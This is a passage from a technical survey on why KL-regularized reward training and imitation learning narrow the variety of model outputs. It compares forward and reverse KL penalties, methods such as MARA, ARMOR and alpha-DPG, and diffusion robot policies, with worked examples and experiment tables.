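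The formula explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. A likely reason is the drift from finite samples, which the penalty resists only weakly. Suppose a policy should keep A and B at two to one but has drifted to 99% A and 1% B. With the penalty included, a sample of B receives 3.9β more reward than a sample of A. At β = 0.001, that is 0.004 points, and the policy produces B only once in a hundred samples. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as merely opposing the pressure toward collapse and say trainers must tune it carefully.

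### What changes when the penalty is a forward KL

The penalty can also run in the other direction, as β KL(π_ref || π). Because the forward KL heavily penalizes omissions, this version seems better suited to preserving variety. Its optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded outputs again keep their reference ratio, so rare correct answers gain nothing relative to common ones. Reward gaps have a much milder effect. For two outputs that are equally common in the reference model, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 now gives a ratio of about 200 instead of 10^43. Even so, the better output ends up with 99.5% of the probability.

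Training with this penalty is not the same as matching a target by forward KL, as prediction training does. There, the gain from adding a little probability to y is proportional to h(y)/π(y), where h is the fixed target. In the penalized objective, the gain is

R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y).

The second term shrinks as y becomes more common, but the reward does not. Writing the expression as h(y)/π(y) would require the target h(y) = π(y)R(y) + β π_ref(y), which changes whenever the policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target works, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. True forward-KL training toward the tilted distribution G would require supervised fine-tuning on samples from G, which are generally too hard to obtain. Methods that sample many answers and train on the high-scoring ones approximate this training.

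Many language models have been trained with the forward penalty by accident. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled texts, and Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a correct estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate is log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. If a program adds it to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. GRPO's version includes an extra term, π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, to make the estimate less noisy. Only this term affects the average gradient, and it pushes the policy toward a smaller KL(π_ref || π). In Tang and Munos's tests on small problems, the policy converged to the forward-penalty optimum instead of G.

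For texts of many tokens, GRPO's penalty only approximates a forward KL. It compares next-token probabilities along texts that the policy has written, while a true forward KL would use texts written by the reference model. The comparison therefore leaves out continuations of any opening that the policy has stopped using.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the practical consequences by training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tried subtracting each of two estimates from the reward and adding each to the loss.

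| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple log ratio | correct gradient, stable | no penalty on average, unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | wrong gradient, collapse | wrong gradient, stable |

The configuration with the correct gradient also produced the best models, both in mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These results mean that a published value of β is not enough to determine what penalty a model was trained with, and that the exact ratios above apply only when the implementation is correct.

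### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

If the target distribution is the problem, one remedy is to change the target. The equation for the ratio of two outputs shows what reward each would need for them to be equally probable, and GX-Chen and colleagues built a method on this, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and score them.
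2. Set a threshold τ for a good answer. With verifiable rewards it can be a constant. Otherwise it can be an upper percentile of the batch's scores.
3. Among the good answers, choose as the anchor, z, the one with the highest reference probability.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards unchanged.
5. Update the policy with the new rewards and the usual penalty.

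In the programming example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8. B is half as common in the reference model, so its reward rises by 0.1 × log 2 to 0.869. This increase exactly offsets B's lower reference probability, and the optimum becomes 49.8% A, 49.8% B and 0.4% C. The method needs no measure of how different two answers are.

The new target treats every text separately, however. If one method of solving a problem has a thousand acceptable phrasings and another has ten, the first still gets a hundred times as much probability. The target also ignores the probabilities the reference model assigns to answers above the threshold, so a bizarre text with a high score is as probable as a natural one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the change as selectively reducing the penalty for high-reward samples.

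On the task with the integers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned the format and still produced both answers about equally often. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user requests, using a learned reward model to score its answers. They tested it on creative prompts with ten answers each, using a different reward model. RLOO, one of the comparison methods, resembles GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

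| Method | Reward on the test | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA had the highest test rewards, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so reverse-KL MARA can't be distinguished from GRPO on that measure, and forward-KL MARA is only modestly better. Semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, fell below its starting value with all four methods. The experiment was also a weak test of whether MARA can prevent collapse, because GRPO and RLOO barely reduced the number of distinct answers.

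In drug discovery, a model generates molecules as strings of text, and the reward combines properties such as how strongly the molecule is predicted to bind to a protein and whether chemists could make it. The researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, and allowed each run 10,000 reward calculations. MARA found 4% to 12% more unique molecules above the score thresholds than REINVENT alone, but they covered about the same range of structures. The gain also depended on tuning. On the harder of the two tasks at the stricter threshold, REINVENT with a better setting found 1,488 molecules on average, while the best MARA setting found 1,404.

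### What stronger penalties cost

A larger β would also bring the target closer to the reference model. Huang and colleagues tested β values from 0.001 to 1.0. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model without a penalty until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked. Further training lowered that accuracy, even though the reward on the training problems kept rising. They then restarted training from the peak model and added a penalty for moving away from it, so the reference model in this experiment had already been trained on reward.

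With β at 0.1 or below, accuracy improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1.0, the penalty prevented the decline but also prevented further learning. When the researchers used the original base model as the reference, performance quickly deteriorated.

After 100 steps, the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model was sharply lower at higher values of β, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. This pattern is expected when a policy has dropped some of the reference model's behaviors, as when the policy in the programming example nearly stopped producing C. A low reverse KL during training is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its variety.

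Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the penalty for the loss of variety. But their main runs used GRPO's estimate in the loss, and according to Tang and Munos's analysis, the gradient of that estimate already resembles the gradient of a forward-KL penalty. An estimate with the correct reverse-KL gradient gave the same pattern in accuracy, which suggests that direction is not the whole explanation.

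Their own method, ARMOR, drops the penalty. It adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of sampled answers, so training keeps reinforcing solutions that the policy might otherwise abandon. This step alone stopped the decline. ARMOR also trains a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which raised accuracy further. Starting from the best checkpoint of ordinary training, ARMOR raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 45.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct rose less, from 60.5% to 62.3% and from 70.6% to 72.2%. ARMOR therefore mainly helped the models solve problems more reliably, and did less to widen the range of problems they could solve.

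The penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model has. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment whose reference policy chose continuous actions and achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers kept the policy's average action fixed and varied the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance fell. A narrow reference policy gives almost no probability to nearby actions, so even small improvements lead to a very large penalty.

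Updating the reference model during training avoids some of the loss in accuracy caused by the penalty. ARMOR worked better when the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. Zhang et al. (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, combine regular updates with a correctly implemented penalty and report up to 6 percentage points higher accuracy on the AIME than DAPO, which has no penalty. They also changed other parts of the algorithm, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently did not prevent good results.

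But each update also lets the policy move further from the original model. If training reaches the optimum and that policy becomes the new reference model, the next optimum is proportional to the original probabilities times exp(2R/β). Ten such rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01, and they reduce the half-working program C from one solution in ten to one in 10^14.

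## Does the direction of the KL divergence explain the collapse?

The direction of the KL divergence explains only part of the collapse. Reverse KL can favor a narrow policy when the model cannot match its target or has not yet reached it. If the model matches its target, the divergence is zero in both directions, so the direction makes no difference.

Many papers state the claim without these conditions. Training with the usual penalty minimizes a reverse KL to the tilted target, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says this makes GRPO and related methods susceptible to collapse. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, goes further, saying that under reverse KL a policy can collapse onto a single mode without being penalized for it.

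### A small numerical comparison

Take a target that gives two answers 49% each and a third answer 2%. The table compares three policies that miss it.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Uniform: one third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Only the first answer | infinite | 0.71 |

The forward KL is much lower for the uniform policy, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to an answer that makes up half the target. The reverse KL is slightly lower for the narrow policy, because the uniform one gives the third answer 33% when the target gives it 2%.

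Which policy reverse KL favors depends on how rare the third answer is in the target. If the target is 45%, 45% and 10%, the reverse KL is 0.70 for the narrow policy and 0.20 for the uniform one, so it now favors the uniform policy. Reverse KL therefore leads to a narrow policy only when the available broad policies often give answers that are very rare in the target.

The reverse KL also penalizes collapse. When a policy gives an answer zero probability, that answer's term is zero, as *TMPO* points out, but the lost probability goes to other answers and their terms grow. A policy that keeps only one of m equally common answers has a reverse KL of log m, which is 0.69 for two answers and 6.9 for a thousand.

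*TMPO* also argues that a forward KL below δ guarantees that every probability is within √(δ/2) of its target value, and that GRPO-style training cannot offer this guarantee. The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which applies equally to the reverse KL. For the narrow policy in the table, the reverse KL limits the error in any probability to at most 0.56, and the largest actual error is 0.49.

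### How strongly each direction restores a lost answer

Neither divergence would hold a flexible policy at the narrow distribution. With a softmax policy π and a target p, a gradient step that lowers the forward KL changes the logit of answer a in proportion to

p_a − π_a,

and a step that lowers the reverse KL changes it in proportion to

π_a [KL(π || p) − log(π_a/p_a)].

For the second answer, which the narrow policy has almost dropped, these expressions are 0.48 and 0.045. Both are positive, so both kinds of training make the answer more likely, but forward KL pushes about ten times as hard. The gap widens as the answer becomes rarer: at a probability of one in a million, the forward expression is 0.49 and the reverse one is about 0.000014. So even when both directions have the same optimum, reverse KL can take far longer to recover an answer the policy has almost dropped.

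Sampling adds to the difficulty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), another paper on image generation, points out that the KL constraint applies only to samples the policy generates, so a rare answer missing from a batch gets no direct correction.

### The argument that the target is at fault

GX-Chen and colleagues accept the labels "mode seeking" and "mass covering" when the family of distributions being fitted is too restrictive to contain the target. They illustrate this by fitting a Gaussian, which has only a mean and a spread to adjust. Suppose the target has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best reverse-KL fit sits on one peak and misses the other. The best forward-KL fit is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so it puts much of its probability where the target has almost none. At 0, its density is almost 30 times the target's.

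When the researchers replaced the Gaussian with a distribution that had a separate probability for each outcome, both directions of the KL divergence recovered a complex target. They count large language models among such flexible distributions. If that is right, a well-trained policy ends up close to its target with either direction, and if the policy is narrow, the target was narrow too. They therefore attribute the collapse to the target. In their experiment with the integers 1 and 2, changing the target through MARA gave more variety at the same level of correctness under both forward and reverse KL penalties.

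Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, conclude the opposite, naming reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety. In their experiments, a model trained with reverse KL used a single style of solution, while one trained with forward KL used several. Their method sorts the training questions by how well the reference model answers them. On difficult questions, the policy trains on reward alone. On questions the reference model has nearly mastered, the policy trains only to stay close to that model. The forward-KL version does this by supervised training on answers the reference model produced before training began.

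This method improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction. The method also changes which questions the penalty applies to and where the samples come from, and it works much like rehearsal of old material. Li and colleagues also found that pass@k fell in models trained with no KL term, so the decline doesn't require reverse KL.

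### The reference model with wrong answers removed

Verifiable rewards allow a more precise version of the disagreement. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) both argue that with such rewards the target is sound, and that the collapse comes from the divergence used to approach it. Dymetman is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

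Their preferred target is the filtered model. It keeps the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions and gives wrong answers a probability of zero. If the reference model is correct with probability s, then

p\*(y) = π_ref(y)/s for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones.

Suppose a reference model solves a problem 15% of the time by one method and 5% by another, and otherwise fails. The filtered model solves it 75% of the time by the first method and 25% by the second.

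Plain reward maximization gives no reason to choose this distribution over any other that is always correct. A distance from the reference model does. For any distribution q that produces only correct answers,

KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || p\*) + log(1/s).

The last term does not depend on q, so the filtered model is the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model. In the example, its distance is log 5, or 1.61.

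As β approaches zero, the tilted target G of the usual penalized objective also approaches the filtered model p\*. With a reference accuracy of 20% and β = 0.1, the two distributions differ by only about 0.02% of the probability. But the filtered model cannot be the target of a reverse KL. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, while the filtered model gives wrong answers exactly zero. KL(π || p\*) is therefore infinite for every policy a language model can represent, and cannot be used to rank them. The forward KL does not have this problem, because it averages only over correct answers.

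Dymetman calls this a structural impossibility that no choice of β can remove, but on its own it explains little of the collapse. Ordinary training aims at G, which has a finite reverse KL and is practically the same as p\* at small β. A policy that reached G would have all the variety of the filtered model, so the argument depends on what happens when the policy can't reach G.

### Why a limited model may settle on a few answers

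Write μ for a policy's accuracy. With a reward of 1 or 0, the difference in the penalized objective between two policies π′ and π is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′ || π_ref) − KL(π || π_ref)].

When β is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a much larger departure from the reference model. Dymetman illustrates this with three correct answers and two wrong ones. The filtered model splits its probability 20%, 44% and 36% among the correct answers. One alternative policy keeps those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third correct answer 88% of the time, leaving about 10% for the other two. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

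The filtered model would do better than both, so the example matters only if the filtered model is unattainable. Dymetman argues that it often is. To write each token of an answer in the right proportions, the filtered model needs to multiply the reference probability of each possible token by the chance that the reference model would succeed after it. For a difficult problem, this would require predicting which openings lead to a solution before writing any of them. Dymetman cites earlier work proving that, for some simple checks, no standard language model can represent the filtered distribution.

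Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to make each successive token nearly certain. Among the policies a limited model can represent, the most accurate therefore tend to be narrow, and a small β pushes training toward them. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

β alone gives little indication of how accurate the target distribution is. A target that is 90% correct requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman recommends choosing the accuracy and calculating β from it.

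### The 27-sequence experiment

Dymetman tested the prediction on a model small enough for exact calculation. Every output is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine are correct. The reference model, in which each token can depend on all the earlier ones, is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The last token cannot depend directly on the first, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model.

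Gradient ascent on the penalized objective gave these results:

| β | Entropy of the policy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

Entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model, while accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The pattern held across eight randomly generated reference models, with an average entropy of 0.23 at β = 0.02.

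Dymetman then looked for the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL to the filtered model. Its forward KL was about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. He concludes that the bigram family could have stayed much closer to the target and that the objective drove training away from the target. But in this family, minimizing forward KL preserves variety by allowing wrong answers. The forward-KL policy was correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model. If the reference model had been perfectly uniform, the best forward-KL policy would have been uniform over all 27 sequences and learned nothing.

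The bigram restriction also doesn't account for the whole collapse. A bigram policy that is always correct can use only one sequence for each middle token, so it has to give up at least six of the nine correct sequences, but not eight. For example, a policy that copies each token into the next position produces 000, 111 and 222, which are all correct. If it keeps these in their reference proportions, it is closer to the reference model than a policy that produces only 000, so it scores higher under the penalized objective at every β above zero.

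The policy thus went from three sequences to one because gradient ascent failed to find the better policy. At small β, the better policy scores only slightly higher on the objective. If the reference model produced the three sequences equally often, the difference at β = 0.01 would be 0.01 × log 3, or about 0.011 on a scale where full accuracy is worth 1.

Dymetman also used exact gradients to train a policy whose last token could depend on both earlier ones, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the policy still collapsed when training started from the reference model, but the collapse was much weaker when training started from a solution found with a moderate β. Neither sampling noise nor a limited model can explain this. Early in training, the large gain from accuracy favors the correct answers that are already common, and by the time accuracy is high, the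 pull of reverse KL on the rarer correct answers has become very weak.

The bigram policy in this experiment cannot represent its reference model, whereas in language-model training the policy starts as an exact copy of its reference. A large model's limits may therefore matter less than the bigram policy's, or at least matter in different ways.

### Moving between the divergences on Lean proofs

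Kruszewski and colleagues studied the choice of divergence in a real language model. Their method, α-DPG, keeps the filtered model as its target and uses a family of divergences controlled by a number α. At α = 0 the divergence is the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL.

The family makes the exchange between accuracy and variety explicit. For a policy with accuracy μ, the divergence is

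D_α = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α D_α(π_c, p\*),

where π_c is the policy's distribution over correct answers alone. The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes the wrong mixture of correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and the second stays finite, so accuracy dominates. At α = 0, the first term is only −log μ.

In one of their examples, two correct answers should each have a probability of 50%. A broad policy gives each of them 33% and is wrong the rest of the time. A peaked policy gives them 80% and 10%. At α = 0, the broad policy has the lower divergence, 0.42 compared with 0.57. At α = 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.75 for the broad policy and 0.58 for the peaked one.

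A true forward KL calls for samples from the target, which nobody can draw efficiently for a hard problem. α-DPG instead samples from the current policy and gives each answer the score

min[(p\*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M],

where M is a cap that the researchers set at 10. Wrong answers score −1. A correct answer scores 0 if the policy already produces it as often as the filtered model would, and more if the policy produces it too rarely. When the filtered model would produce an answer 16 times as often as the policy does, the score is 15 at α = 0, which the cap reduces to 10. It is 3 at α = 0.5 and 0.003 at α = 0.999. The calculation also needs the reference model's accuracy on each problem, and the researchers estimated this from the same four samples they used for training. A more careful estimate from 128 samples gave no clear improvement.

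They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They used 10,000 solvable problems, holding out 200 of them for testing. They trained with each method for 200 steps, using 512 proofs per step. They then drew 256 proofs for each test problem and recorded pass@256 and pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. To measure variety, they calculated the entropy of the lemmas the proofs used.

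| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

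Raising α made single attempts more accurate and the proofs less varied. GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 had similar effects on individual problems. Both made many moderately difficult problems easy, but failed in all 256 attempts on some others that the original model could sometimes solve. At α = 0.25, this happened on only three problems. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, all sixteen proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

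The trend in variety across the α-DPG runs is good evidence that the divergence affects the result, since those runs share a target and a training procedure. The differences in pass@256 are less reliable. The best α-DPG run solved only four more of the 200 test problems than the original model. The score also fell from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97, a drop of nine problems, then rose to 83.5% at α = 0.98, which suggests that a difference of four could easily be noise.

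The runs at high α are also a poor test of reverse KL toward a varied target. At α = 0.999, every correct answer scores almost exactly 0 and every wrong one −1, however common each answer was in the reference model. This is the ordinary reward minus 1, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that the update approaches plain REINFORCE. The loss of variety at high α could therefore occur because the reference model has almost no effect on the objective.

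GRPO with a strong penalty is a closer test, because its objective still includes the reference model. It solved 87.0% of the problems within 256 attempts and 60.7% on a single attempt, close to the results at α = 0. A larger β seems to have achieved most of what changing the divergence did. Even this comparison may not fully separate the two directions of the divergence, since GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has a gradient that resembles that of a forward KL penalty.

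At low values of α, the cap changes the update. Without the cap, training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below because a few rare correct answers received enormous scores. But those scores are how forward KL restores an answer that the policy has nearly lost. With the cap at 10 and α = 0, a proof that is a thousand times too rare gets the same score as one that is eleven times too rare. A proof that never appears in the samples gets no score at any α.

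Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one starting model. None of the runs came near the filtered model, which would be right on every attempt at any problem the original model can solve. Its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%, while the best run reached 72.2%. The results therefore show how training behaves under each divergence over 200 steps, but they are much weaker evidence of where each would eventually lead.

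### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. Both treat penalized reward training as distribution matching. GX-Chen and colleagues grant that reverse KL is mode-seeking when the model is too limited to match its target. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence specifically when gradient descent minimizes it within a restricted family of models. Both would predict the same policy for a perfectly trained model that can represent its target.

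The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as variety. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct and β is small, the target that GX-Chen and colleagues criticize is nearly the same as the filtered model that Dymetman recommends. Dymetman wants to keep the reference model's proportions, while GX-Chen and colleagues want all the correct methods to be common, and no experiment can decide between these aims. The case for blaming the target is much stronger when acceptable answers earn different rewards, because at small β even the exact optimum then concentrates on the answers with the highest reward.

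The factual question is whether large models lose variety because they cannot represent the target, because training takes a bad route to it, or because the target is narrow. An experiment could separate these causes on a task with a known list of correct answers:

1. Train a model by supervised learning on samples from a varied target. If it reproduces the target's proportions, the model can represent it.
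2. Train fresh copies of the original model toward the same target, some with forward KL and some with reverse KL.
3. Repeat this with a second target that makes all correct answers equally likely.
4. Start reverse-KL training from the model in step 1, which already matches the target.

If GX-Chen and colleagues are right, both directions should produce similar variety in step 2, and changing the target in step 3 should have a larger effect. If Kruszewski and colleagues are right, reverse KL should lose answers even when the target is fixed. If a model keeps its variety in step 4 but loses it in step 2, that would show that the route causes the loss. Dymetman's result with the less restricted policy supports this third explanation, though only for 27 sequences.

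Kruszewski and colleagues propose a related test, in which α rises gradually during training. If the final model is more varied than one trained at a high α throughout, they would attribute the difference to the course of training. If the two are equally narrow, the explanation would be that the best policy the model can represent under that divergence is itself narrow. The test would need long runs, since a model trained for less time at high α could also be more varied simply because it has not finished collapsing.

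## Do prediction-trained models cover everything their demonstrators did?

Prediction-trained models often miss some of what their demonstrators did, and they also do things no demonstrator did. A model trained on log loss matches the demonstration distribution only at the exact minimum of that loss over unlimited data. In practice, the data are finite, the model can represent only some distributions, and training may stop far from the best of them. Users then often sample from the model in a way that removes its rarer behaviors.

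### Too few demonstrations per situation

A robot's camera images and joint positions almost never repeat exactly, so a set of demonstrations usually contains one action for each situation. Even if the demonstrator grasps boxes from the left half the time, each recorded situation comes with a single grasp. The training loss is then lowest for a policy that always repeats the recorded action. The data are equally consistent with a demonstrator who varies and one who always acts the same way in a given situation but switches abruptly between similar ones.

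In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with an artificial demonstrator that chose numbers equally often from four separate ranges. Each training set had 1,000 examples, split into 1,000 situations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred. In situations from its training data, the policy trained on one action per situation kept to a single range, while the policy trained on a hundred per situation used all four evenly. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely increased the number of ranges the first policy reached.

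Their explanation uses the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With p̂ for the actions recorded in a situation,

W(π, p) ≤ W(π, p̂) + W(p̂, p).

A policy that memorizes its data makes the first term on the right small, so the policy's distance from the demonstrator p is close to the second term. On average, the second term shrinks only when the data contain more actions for the same situation.

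With 100,000 examples, the policy trained on one action per situation caught up with the others, because it had learned from neighboring situations instead of memorizing each one. Language models depend on the same kind of generalization, since a long passage rarely appears twice with different continuations.

For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated a robot unloading boxes from a truck. At randomly chosen moments, they reset the simulation and queried the demonstrator, a planning program, for ten actions from the same state. In one state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the policy trained on this data covered three of them, while ten from a policy trained on ordinary recordings all approached the same one. The two training sets were the same size, but the one with repeated queries took about 30 times as much computation to collect.

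Longer training made the ordinary policy less varied as it memorized more. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff between coverage and reliability among checkpoints of imitation-trained robot policies. It uses pass@k at large k to measure how broadly a checkpoint can succeed.

The lost behaviors matter most when reward training follows. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) defines demonstrator action coverage, which requires the policy to have some chance of sampling each action the demonstrator would take. With weaker coverage, reward training may need more attempts before the policy samples a useful action. *TMRL* (2026) reports that the action distributions of standard imitation policies routinely collapse in unfamiliar situations, which can leave the policy unable to sample the best action.

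### When a model averages left and right

If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), a model that outputs one number and trains on squared error minimizes its loss by steering straight into the obstacle (0). Its squared error is then always 1. If it always predicts −1 or always predicts +1, its average squared error is 2, because the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

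Squared error is the log loss of a Gaussian with a fixed spread, so this is still prediction training. The failure comes from the model class, which allows only one peak. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it can give the words "left" and "right" half the probability each. In a similar example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone can pass an obstacle on either side, and a simple Gaussian policy may produce an invalid action.

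In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured how averaging hurts performance on four simulated navigation tasks with known routes. A policy trained to output a single path followed the invalid average of those routes on all four tasks and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways.

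Averaging can occur in reward training too. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent started midway between goals in opposite directions. A Gaussian policy hardly moved, while a more flexible policy reached different goals on different attempts.

That more flexible policy was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action. During training, the program adds noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict that noise, given the situation and the noise level. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps. Different starting noise can lead to different actions.

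The network still trains on squared error, but it averages over the original actions that could have produced the noisy value it sees. In the obstacle example, for a noisy value x and noise with standard deviation σ, the best guess of the original action is

tanh(x/σ²).

At x = 0.5 and σ = 3, the guess is about 0.06, close to the average of left and right. At σ = 0.3, it is above 0.999, because a value of 0.5 almost certainly came from +1. As the noise shrinks, each sample moves toward one side or the other. Flow-matching policies similarly turn noise into actions by following paths they learn from the data.

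Some robot policies instead use a hidden code to determine which action the model produces. To identify one of K equally common routes, the code must carry at least log K nats of information about the action, or about 2.8 nats for 16 routes. A common training objective penalizes this information. Datres and colleagues prove that a trained model retains at most a constant divided by the penalty's weight. They expect the default weight in ACT, a robot imitation method, to produce policies with a single peak.

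A model that can represent several peaks may still learn only one. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot could turn a T-shaped object by pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise, and the researchers put equal numbers of demonstrations of each in every training batch. Each of the ten training runs still produced a policy that pushed almost entirely in one direction. The favored direction differed between runs, so neither the data nor the shape of the object explains the preference.

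Success rates often don't reveal such losses. In the tissue experiment, one policy collapsed onto a single grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrations in five popular simulation benchmarks contain an average of 1.0 to about 1.2 distinct actions per situation, depending on the benchmark. Single-output policies remained competitive on these benchmarks, where there was little variety to lose.

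### Probability on behavior nobody showed

A predictor can cover every demonstrated behavior and still be unreliable, because log loss only lightly penalizes putting a small amount of probability on behavior that never occurs in the data. This error is hard to avoid for an action model that covers separate peaks. If one noise value produces "left" and another produces "right", a continuous model maps some of the values between them to actions that steer into the obstacle.

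A model might choose an action by multiplying standard normal noise by a slope L and clipping the result to between −1 and +1. If an obstacle lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the model hits it 38% of the time when L is 1 and 4% of the time when L is 10. A larger L reduces collisions but makes the action more sensitive to small changes in the noise, and common methods for stabilizing training discourage such sensitivity.

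Datres and colleagues found this pattern with a flow-matching policy. On tasks with two and four routes, the policy's output was highly sensitive to the noise, and it succeeded at least 99% of the time. On two tasks with 16 routes, its output was much less sensitive. When the researchers interpolated between noise values that led to different routes, the invalid fractions were 0.46 and 0.55. The policy covered at least 15 of the 16 routes on both tasks but succeeded on only 47% and 41% of attempts. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only an association.

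*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could express both left and right turns but could be inconsistent in complex city navigation. To address this, the paper adds a second output to the network that learns to predict a single action during training, then removes that output before use.

Small errors accumulate in text. If a language model puts 0.1% of its probability at each step on tokens that no competent writer would use, about 39% of its 500-token replies will contain at least one such token.

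### What low-temperature sampling removes

A common response to stray tokens is to sample at a low temperature. The program divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the programming example used throughout, with whole behaviors as the choices:

| Temperature | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
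| 1 | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Low temperature nearly eliminates the exploit X, which was rare among the demonstrators. It also nearly eliminates B, although B is as good as A. Sampling at T = 0.5 gives the same distribution as KL-penalized reward training at β = 1 with the reference model's log probability as the reward. In general, the two distributions match when 1/T = 1 + 1/β. A low temperature therefore favors common outputs, and it can make a predictor look collapsed when its probabilities are still varied. The match is only approximate for whole texts, because language models apply the temperature to each token separately.

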